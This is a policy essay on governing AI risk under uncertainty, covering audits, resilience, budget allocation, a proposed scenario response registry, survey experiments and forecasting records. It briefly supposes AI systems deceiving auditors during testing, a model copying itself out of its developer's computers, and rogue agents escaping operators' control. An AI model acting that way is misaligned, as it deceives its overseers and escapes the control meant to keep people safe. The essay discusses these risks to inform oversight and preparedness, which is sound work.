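The two camps can support the same audit for different reasons. One might want early warning of a system that could escape control, and the other might want to know whether a product is safe to use in hospitals. American constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Such an agreement is most useful when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute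 has no prospect of ending soon, as in much of AI policy.

An agreement between people with different views of AI can also break down without much warning. Suppose auditors report that a new model deceived them during testing. Someone who fears an AI takeover may want to halt training, while someone who sees deception as an engineering problem may want the developer to fix it and continue. The two sides agreed to collect the evidence, but never agreed on what to do with it. They may also agree on something as vague as "responsible development", which commits nobody to anything. Both problems are smaller if the agreement names a specific measure and the finding that would reopen the discussion.

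Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on aims instead. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their future, and enough stability between rival powers to make this possible. In a Fudan University introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper, Yuan (2026) highlights its point that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their "capacity for self-determination". This shared aim could help start negotiations, because neither country would have to accept the other's view of how dangerous AI is. But it gives a finance ministry little guidance, since people who want to race and people who want to halt could both claim to be protecting self-determination.

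*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a more practical guide, written by three researchers with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide advises governments to spend less effort on predicting each harm and more on making society resilient, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the ability to adapt. A health ministry could apply this without knowing how likely a cyberattack is. It could replace software that hospitals no longer update, separate their networks so that one malware infection doesn't reach them all, and keep some money in reserve for unforeseen problems.

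Governments can't wait for better estimates, because firms and individuals are already adopting AI. The share of firms using it across OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Even if governments focus on vulnerabilities, they still have to judge probabilities, because a country has far more weak points than it can fix. Choosing whether to strengthen hospitals or power stations, for example, requires some idea of which are more likely to fail.

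Resilience keeps much of its value as expectations change. RAND argues in separate work that it becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe, systemic and likely to spread. In milder futures, it may mainly protect profits and competitive positions. A resilient country that loses the race to advanced AI could even do better in the long run than the winner, if the winner suffers more disruption. The argument probably doesn't extend to a hostile superintelligence, which might defeat ordinary defences.

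### Where compromise fails

Narayanan and Kapoor support many of these measures but think that compromise between the two camps is generally "unlikely to work". They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that some policies help in one future and do harm in another. Open models are one example, and limits on who can build powerful AI are another. Such limits might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market if AI is a normal technology. The central control required to defend against a superintelligence conflicts with the dispersed power required to defend against people who misuse AI for their own ends.

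A compromise between two policies can be worse than either one. Suppose a government bans half of the leading developers from publishing their models' weights. Anyone who wants a powerful model can still download one from the other half, so the ban does almost nothing to limit access to such models. But it leaves the public with fewer models to choose from and researchers with fewer to study.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to beliefs in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They regard their view and that of "AI 2027" as two coherent accounts of how technology changes society, and warn that combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A policy designed for a future halfway between the two accounts might therefore suit neither.

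This is a good argument against compromising on every measure, but a mixed programme does not have to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that transparency helps in either future, so nobody needs to compromise on it. They also consider compromise healthy in research funding. A government can pay one team to study how criminals use AI and another to study deceptive models, and neither project undermines the other. The government can combine measures that are each coherent without believing that the future will be an average of the two.

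The objection still applies to open models, licences and limits on training, which are the measures that would matter most if one camp turned out to be right. A government may do better to decide on these in stages. It could delay the release of a very capable model's weights while researchers test the model and defenders repair their systems, then allow the release if the evidence is reassuring. Every month of delay protects the companies that already have such models, so this approach isn't neutral. It also needs a deadline so that the delay does not become a permanent ban.

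### Choices that an agreed list leaves out

A list of sensible measures can keep growing without anyone deciding which to adopt. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects more than 2,200 measures from 47 sets of recommendations. It sorts them by who would act, at what stage and against which risk, which helps officials find options but not choose which few to fund.

The joint article's list is much shorter, but it takes no position on the most consequential disputes, which are over licences, export controls, downloadable models and a halt to training. It also does not rank the measures it includes, so it would not help CAISI decide what to cut.

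Some of the agreed measures would also become controversial if a government enforced them. Hardly anyone wants AI to have sole control of a power grid. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. A strict rule might require some operators to redesign systems they have only just installed. They would object, and their customers might have to pay more.

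Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should begin with the measures that different sides can accept, because if they can't manage these, there is little hope for more radical ones. This is a persuasive argument about what to do first, since a licensing system needs people who can test models, and a verified slowdown also needs inspectors and whistleblowers. CAISI's budget shows that general agreement on the value of testing hasn't been enough to get it funded, so funding the agreed measures would be a real choice.

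A government that starts with the agreed measures still has to make decisions about the disputed ones. While it builds up its testing body, companies will keep training models and publishing weights, so leaving the rules unchanged is itself a policy. A mixed programme therefore needs an explicit interim position on each disputed measure, even if that position is to allow the activity for another six months.

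### If there is little time

Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. The leaders of some AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. According to an essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, nuclear strategists had time to adapt after the first weapons appeared, but strategists facing AGI may not, so the United States and its rivals may need to build safeguards in advance.

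Recent laws show how slow even popular measures can be. California will publish its first summary of AI incidents at least two years and four months after its governor asked for expert advice, and New York's first summary will follow a year later. If AI becomes able to replace the best AI researchers during 2027, that will happen before New York publishes its summary.

AI could also reach the triggers before the preparations are finished. The threshold that Sarma and colleagues suggest for software projects is "several weeks" of work. If that means at least two 40-hour working weeks, AI has to complete 80-hour tasks to reach it. In February 2026, task length was 12 hours. If it has doubled every three months since then, it reached 80 hours in October 2026. If it has doubled every seven months, it will reach 80 hours in September 2027. A portable benefit system that a legislature began designing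 in early 2026 would probably be unfinished on either date.

Sarma and colleagues answer that governments should start immediately and prioritise what they can do quickly. Within months, a government can move money to an existing testing body, arrange early access to new models, and warn hospitals about software flaws. It may also have more power than it has used. The US Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models under export-control law without waiting for Congress to pass an AI bill. Slower preparations are still worth starting, because the shortest timelines may be wrong and a half-built scheme can be finished sooner than one not yet begun.

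This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If a take-off began in 2027, better testing might reveal the danger, but there would be little time to make the systems safe, and only slowing AI development could provide more. Someone confident that a take-off is close therefore has good reason to put oversight first, while someone who is unsure has more reason to support the mix. The mix should still include drafting the legal powers and building the verification equipment for a slowdown, since a government can't improvise either after a trigger.

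### Which measures help in which futures

These arguments suggest the following rough classification when applied to the Government Office for Science's five scenarios. A measure counts as harmful only if it makes matters worse, not if it goes unused.

| Measure | Programme | Useful in which futures | Harmful in which futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government specialists who can test and track AI | Oversight and harm detection | All, especially Take-Off | None |
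| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Harm detection | All, though they may come too late in Take-Off | None, if the reporting burden on small firms is light |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Oversight | All, especially Take-Off | Slow Burn, slightly, if the costs keep out new competitors |
| Backup systems and faster repair of software flaws | Integration | All, especially Open Frontier, but of limited use against a hostile superintelligence | None |
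| Unemployment benefits and retraining schemes prepared in advance | Integration | Transformation Economy and Take-Off | None, though Slow Burn would leave them mostly idle |
| A ban on AI having sole control of critical systems | Oversight | Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off | Augmented Growth, if the ban continues after systems become reliable |
| Support for open models | Integration | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Take-Off, and Open Frontier if attackers benefit more than defenders |
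| Licences that limit who can train powerful models | Oversight | Take-Off | Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, by concentrating the market |
| A verified international halt to frontier training | Oversight | Take-Off, if it starts early enough | Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, by delaying benefits |

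## Whether to concentrate effort or spread it

Even if a measure can help in every future, a government may do better to spend its next million pounds elsewhere. The measure's programme may already have nearly all the money it can use well, or so little that another million would achieve nothing. How far a government should concentrate its effort therefore depends on how results grow with effort.

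### Three patterns of growth

Suppose a government has nine units of budget for the three programmes, which are equally effective. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Under diminishing returns, each extra unit of effort adds less benefit than the one before. If *x* units of effort in a programme produce a benefit of √*x*, putting nine units into one programme yields √9, or 3. Splitting them equally among three such programmes yields 3 × √3, or about 5.2.

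When a programme has a threshold, effort below it achieves nothing. If each programme yields no benefit below six units and a fixed benefit of 6 at six or more, putting nine units into one programme yields 6, while spreading them so that no programme reaches six yields 0. The last three units in the concentrated programme add nothing, so the government would do better to spend them on something without a threshold.

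The programmes can also work as layers, each stopping some of the harm that the others let through. Suppose every three units of effort put into a programme halve the harm that gets past it, but no programme can bring that harm below 20%, because there are some attacks it can't stop. Nine units in one programme would then leave 20% of the harm, instead of the 12.5% they would leave without the limit. Three units in each of three programmes would leave 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½), as would six units in one and three in another (¼ × ½). Effort therefore doesn't have to be split evenly, but it is wasteful to keep adding it to a programme that has reached its limit.

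The result for layers assumes that the programmes fail independently. Suppose instead that they all succeed or fail together for a share *s* of the harm. Spreading then leaves 0.5*s* + 0.125(1 − *s*) of the harm. If *s* is above 0.2, this is more than the 20% that concentrating leaves, so concentrating is better.

People who want to put one programme first usually think it is more effective than the others. Diminishing returns limit how much concentration that advantage justifies. If oversight yields 2√*x* and the other programmes still yield √*x*, the best division is six units for oversight and 1.5 for each of the others, with a total benefit of about 7.3. An even split yields 6.9, and oversight alone yields 6.

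In practice, a government adds to programmes that already exist. If three equally effective programmes have six, two and one units of funding, and each programme's benefit grows with the square root of its funding, the next unit adds about 0.20 to the benefit of the largest, 0.32 to that of the middle one and 0.41 to that of the smallest. This is the usual reason for moving money to a neglected programme, but it fails if that programme is still far below the minimum funding it needs to work.

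### Which measures fit which pattern

Each of the three programmes contains measures of more than one kind. Testing new models probably has diminishing returns, because testers can start with the best-known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and each later test covers something rarer or less serious. Repairing software flaws is similar if operators fix the worst ones first. Surveys of AI use follow the square-root pattern almost exactly, since doubling the number of firms in a random sample reduces sampling error by only about 30%.

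Some programmes achieve little until they reach a threshold. If the inspectors verifying a halt covered American data centres but not Chinese ones, neither country would have much reason to stop. A benefit scheme doesn't help people who have lost their jobs until it can pay them, and a centre for sharing reports of attacks is of little use until enough banks and utilities have joined.

Defences against biological attacks work in layers. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, a DNA supplier can reject a suspicious order, a laboratory can notice an outbreak early, and doctors can treat the people who fall ill. Different organisations run these defences using different methods, so it is plausible that many of their failures are independent.

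The defences are less likely to fail independently when they run on AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a flaw in one company's models let terrorists get past the safeguards and also made the laboratory's tools unreliable, two layers would fail together. Using models from several companies would help, unless they shared the flaw.

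The choice also depends on which resource a government is dividing. Money can usually be split, but a bill that gets half the time it needs doesn't become law. A government might therefore reasonably spread its money over three programmes and concentrate its legislative time on one bill. That bill could include measures from all three programmes, but each added clause can bring new opponents, as the clause on state laws did for the draft Great American AI Act.

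### How governments divide their effort now

No government publishes a breakdown of its spending by these three programmes. The closest figures are for the bodies that test advanced models, and Britain's are the most detailed.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* gives the AI Security Institute £69 million for research and development in that financial year. The department planned £60 million for 2026–27, a cut of 13%. It provides these figures as context, not as firm commitments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 spending review promised the institute £240 million, which would fit £60 million a year for four years.

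In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute. Over two years this would double the planned £60 million a year, and over four it would add half. The money was part of a larger package. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports two further items, a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their operators' control and a fund for cybersecurity in public services. Classified by what they act on, the main security items and the research on jobs divide as follows:

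| New British funding, October 2026 | Amount | Main programme |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Oversight |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to rogue AI agents | £40 million | Harm detection |
| Biosecurity laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million | Integration |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | Integration |
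| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60 million | Integration |
| Cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24 million | Integration |
| Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10 million a year | Integration |

Excluding the research on jobs, which has only an annual figure, integration gets £319 million of the £479 million total, or about two-thirds. Oversight gets a quarter and detection about 8%. These shares are rough, since the items may cover different periods and the biosecurity money would also help against natural diseases. Even so, the government does not appear to neglect defences outside the AI industry. Its spending favours security over research on how AI will affect work, which gets £10 million a year.

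The government spends more on promoting AI than on the AI Security Institute. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities, of which £500 million would go directly into AI firms and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is more than four times the £360 million that the spending review and the October Budget together promised the institute.

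The American and European figures are less detailed. CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists.

Ranking the three bodies by size would mean little, because they do different jobs. The British figures cover research and development, and the AI Security Institute also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. CAISI's budget has to cover testing, monitoring and advice. Only the European office enforces a law, and it also promotes the use of AI. Its staff count includes everyone, so it can't be compared with the British institute's count of 100 or more technical staff.

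Even the British figures are hard to follow over time. DSIT's accounts show no research spending by the institute in 2024–25 because it is recorded there as established at the start of 2025–26, although it already existed in February 2025, when the technology secretary renamed it. Computer Weekly reported that ministers announced in July 2026 that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its later spending may appear in another department's accounts.

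### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that in most cases nobody knows what to do when a safeguard fails. It covers the safety policies that AI companies write for their most capable models, and the institutions around them. Budgets for testing and defence don't show whether anyone has this knowledge.

Mengesha finds that most current effort goes into prevention, a category that includes alignment work, testing, usage rules, audits and regulation. Response measures, which include withdrawing or patching a model, handling incidents, coordinating between sectors and managing a crisis, are much less developed, and coordination between organisations is the least developed of these.

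Company policies contain clear triggers. For example, a developer may promise to withhold a model that reaches a certain level of capability until specified safeguards are in place. But each trigger applies to only one company and one type of danger. They don't cover a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. In such a crisis, the developer, the cloud provider and the government might be discussing their plans together for the first time.

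Part of the explanation is that one organisation pays while many others benefit, the same incentive problem that keeps small power companies from buying backup systems. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha adds evidence from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to give less. AI companies and governments are similarly unsure how much danger is too much and how others would respond.

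Other fields have partial solutions. The international scale for nuclear incidents gives every country the same words for how serious an accident is. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical sector, such as energy, brings that sector's operators together to share information. Governments built these arrangements over decades, often after disasters, and Mengesha thinks there may not be that much time with AI.

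### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and a public authority would ask AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies what they would do in each. Every plan would name the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

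Suppose someone steals a model and runs it on rented cloud servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut the servers down within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. A power company plans to disconnect its AI tools as soon as the developer warns it, but the developer plans to warn only the government. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they would leave the stolen model running and the power company uninformed. An official who read all three could find both problems in an afternoon.

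Organisations with good plans could get lighter audits, public computing power or better access to government contracts. Some might also have to put up a bond, which they would lose if they did nothing when their trigger was met. The scenarios could be public, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the detailed plans, since these might help an attacker.

The registry could start small. It needs scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans. Mengesha considers a worldwide system unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and suggests beginning within one country, one industry or a pair of allies.

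The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. The scenarios may leave out the crisis that actually happens. Organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and officials may then feel safer than they are. AI companies could try to narrow the list of scenarios, while agencies could try to widen it to gain power. Exercises would expose some empty plans if they included surprises and people outside the organisation judged the results.

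### Whether the next unit should go to response

Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but argues that the next unit of effort would achieve more elsewhere. These positions are compatible because a programme can deserve the largest share of a budget even when additional effort would achieve more in a much smaller one.

However, the paper doesn't establish this. It draws on research literature and company policies, and doesn't measure budgets or the returns on spending. Scarcity alone doesn't establish it either, because a response system might need a minimum level of spending before it works, and some things are scarce for good reason.

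To choose between prevention and response, a government would need to estimate how much damage extra spending on each would avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 dangerous attempts a year, prevention stops 99% of them, and each of the ten that succeed does £10 million of damage, for a total of £100 million. Another £1 million for prevention might stop two more attempts and save £20 million. The same money spent on response might reduce the damage from each successful attempt by 30% and save £30 million. If it reduced the damage by only 10%, it would save £10 million, and prevention would be the better choice.

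Response is worth more when prevention is weaker. If prevention stopped only 90% of attempts, the same 30% reduction would save £300 million. Some evidence suggests that prevention may be weak. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also told MPs that hackers seemed to have had help from AI when they attacked the Department for Work and Pensions in November. If a harm is irreversible, though, weak prevention is mainly a reason to improve prevention.

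The strongest argument for a registry is its low cost. Twenty specialists at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each would cost $7 million a year, which is trivial for the US government. But that is nearly half of CAISI's budget, so Congress would have to provide new money or CAISI would have to give up much of its testing. Mengesha makes a good case for a small pilot, but not for moving a large share of spending from prevention to response.

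Britain's £40 million agentic security unit is a step in this direction, since it will respond to incidents as well as monitor for them. But it won't by itself tell a hospital what an AI company or cloud provider intends to do in a crisis. The unit could run a registry of those plans, which its own staff could use when responding to incidents.

### Whether fear of catastrophe displaces present harms

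Many critics think that focusing on extinction draws attention away from bias, fraud and other harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, spreading effort is harder than the nine-unit model implies, because any campaign for one programme would weaken support for another.

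The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and preregistered their hypotheses.

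The participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They therefore added separate questions about the likelihood of each harm within ten years and the size of its impact. Reading about existential risk changed the average ratings by these amounts, compared with the control group:

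| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (scale 1–5) | | +0.25 (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

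Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 remained clearly significant. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms.

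Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction. The fall is probably due to chance, though the experiments can't exclude a small displacement. In every group, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

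These results measure public opinion after people read five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and officials might not respond as the public does. The 2024 participants had also heard much less about AI risk than people had by late 2026. Public attention rose sharply that September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction and AI company chiefs called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*).

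The bigger limitation is that worry isn't scarce in the way that money and legislative time are. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten, but a finance minister can't give the same £10 million to both programmes, and a legislature can't use the same week for two bills.

Whether alarm about catastrophe takes money away from work on present harms depends on how much it increases the total budget. Suppose a government spends 100 units on AI risks, half of them on present harms, and alarm about catastrophe reduces that share to 40%. Spending on present harms falls from 50 units to 40 if the total stays at 100, but rises to 60 if the total grows to 150. It falls only if the total grows by less than a quarter.

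The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other, which would make such growth more likely. Emphasising present harms may be the better way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument predates the surge of September 2026, and it too is about attention rather than spending.

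Government decisions are harder to interpret. When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so the institute had not abandoned such harms to focus on catastrophe. The October Budget funded hospital cybersecurity and research on jobs alongside biosecurity. No item in the table of new funding targets bias or misinformation, which Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered among the most pressing risks, but this doesn't show whether ministers would have funded work on them if they had been less worried about rogue AI.

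Evidence about legislative time is limited. In a Commons debate in May 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, a minister pointed to new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the AI Security Institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. Parliament had found time to legislate on a present harm before passing any dedicated law on frontier AI, the reverse of what the critics fear.

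The American evidence is more mixed. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards for advanced AI (ARI 2026). Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, signed the letter alongside groups concerned with extinction, so the two causes can work together. But the letter treats rules on frontier AI as the minimum and lists extra safety requirements for children's chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention. If the Senate passes only one AI bill, the chatbot requirements will be delayed unless that bill includes them.

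## Whether forecasts and warning signs come early enough

A mixed programme holds back its costliest measures until evidence justifies them, so it depends on advance warning. A government might get that warning years ahead from a forecast, or much later from a test result or an incident. Either way, it needs enough time to respond before the harm occurs.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s, whereas the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. That was the median when the survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but it was 2116 when the survey asked about the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect a real difference between the two events, since full automation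 also requires employers to adopt the machines. But a change in wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The dates have also moved quickly. A similar survey in 2022 gave a median of 2060, so researchers' median forecast moved 13 years earlier in a single year. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, an average shift of about six years earlier per year. However, the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most.

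Sarma and colleagues rate three signals as highly robust: the growth in computing power used for training, the amount companies are investing, and the shift towards earlier dates across different forecasting methods. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers add computing power and data. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact lowest. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, so even a high rating does not show when a government should act. The signals are also not fully independent, because the biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest predictions.

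Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but people also forecast test results and company revenues. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
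| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |
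| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

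Most of these errors probably have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, but Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Because one wrong guess about the trend can produce many wrong forecasts, the table is weaker evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate progress than the number of errors suggests.

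Over other periods, forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of FrontierMath scores for 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, and the best system scored 72.6%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted the dates of 32 milestones and, six years after the survey, judged their predictions, taken together, to be "just right".

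Recent forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate what AI can do, but not its effect on the economy. Their largest error in the Epoch AI comparison was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%. That error matters because defenders need time to prepare. The forecasts have been more useful to governments planning for job losses.

Officials should also distrust the ranges forecasters give. For *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever the outcome.

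### Dates that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project often updates its forecasts and explains why, so its record shows what planning by a date would be like. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026 it was moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models were completing longer tasks than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

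In November, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The surprise was one reason the project brought forward its forecast date for AI that can replace the best AI researchers to 2027. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

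These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. The latest shift also rests largely on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Still, a government that relaxed when the dates moved to 2030 would have learned a year later that it might have only months left.

Sarma and colleagues see such revisions as a healthy response to evidence, which seems right. Their view that the difference between AGI arriving in 2027 and in 2030 has "limited operational consequence" is harder to accept, because a benefit scheme that takes three years to legislate and build would be ready by the later date but not the earlier one.

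### The timing condition

Waiting for a signal works only if the time from the signal to the harm is longer than the time it takes to notice the signal, decide what to do and build the response. Call the available time *W*, and the three stages *n*, *d* and *b*. The condition is then:

*W* > *n* + *d* + *b*

Suppose testers find that a new model can disable hospital computer systems, and criminals will have a comparable model six months later. The health ministry takes one month to notice the result and four to agree on a response, and hospitals then take 12 months to install better defences. The response takes 17 months, which is 11 months too long. If the hospitals had done most of the work in advance and needed only two more months, the response would take seven months and still be one month late. The ministry would also have to decide in advance what it will do when such a result appears.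 If that cut the time needed to agree on a response to one month, the hospitals would be ready after four months, two months before criminals have their model.

A government rarely knows *W*. If *W* is equally likely to be three, six or 18 months, a seven-month response has a one-in-three chance of succeeding and a four-month response has a two-in-three chance. Being late also matters more when the harm is irreversible, as loss of control could be.

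The government can gain time by choosing an earlier signal. For example, a model's first success at finding flaws in a practice network comes before its first successful attack on a hospital. But many models that find such flaws may never be used in an attack, so an earlier signal usually brings more false alarms.

### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. During the 16 months of the first postponement, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow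 about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, or 40-fold if it doubled every three.

American states have moved faster. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In both states, the main effect comes about a year and a half after the vote or signature, and noticing the problem and drafting a bill took additional time.

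These delays are partly useful, because companies need time to prepare and regulators have to hire staff and write detailed rules. A law that took effect overnight might produce worse audits. But because of the delays, a legislature has to either act on signals that appear well before the danger or pass laws that let officials respond quickly later.

The US executive branch has shown that a government can act quickly when it already has the power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

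This case shows that the decision stage can be very short, but it is weaker evidence about whether warnings work, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. An order to withdraw a model does not repair a power company's software, so it shortens only some kinds of response. Because the action rested on executive discretion, a later official could refuse to act despite much stronger evidence, or block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A statute that specified the evidence required and set a time limit for review could keep most of the speed with less risk of abuse.

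### The test incident of July 2026

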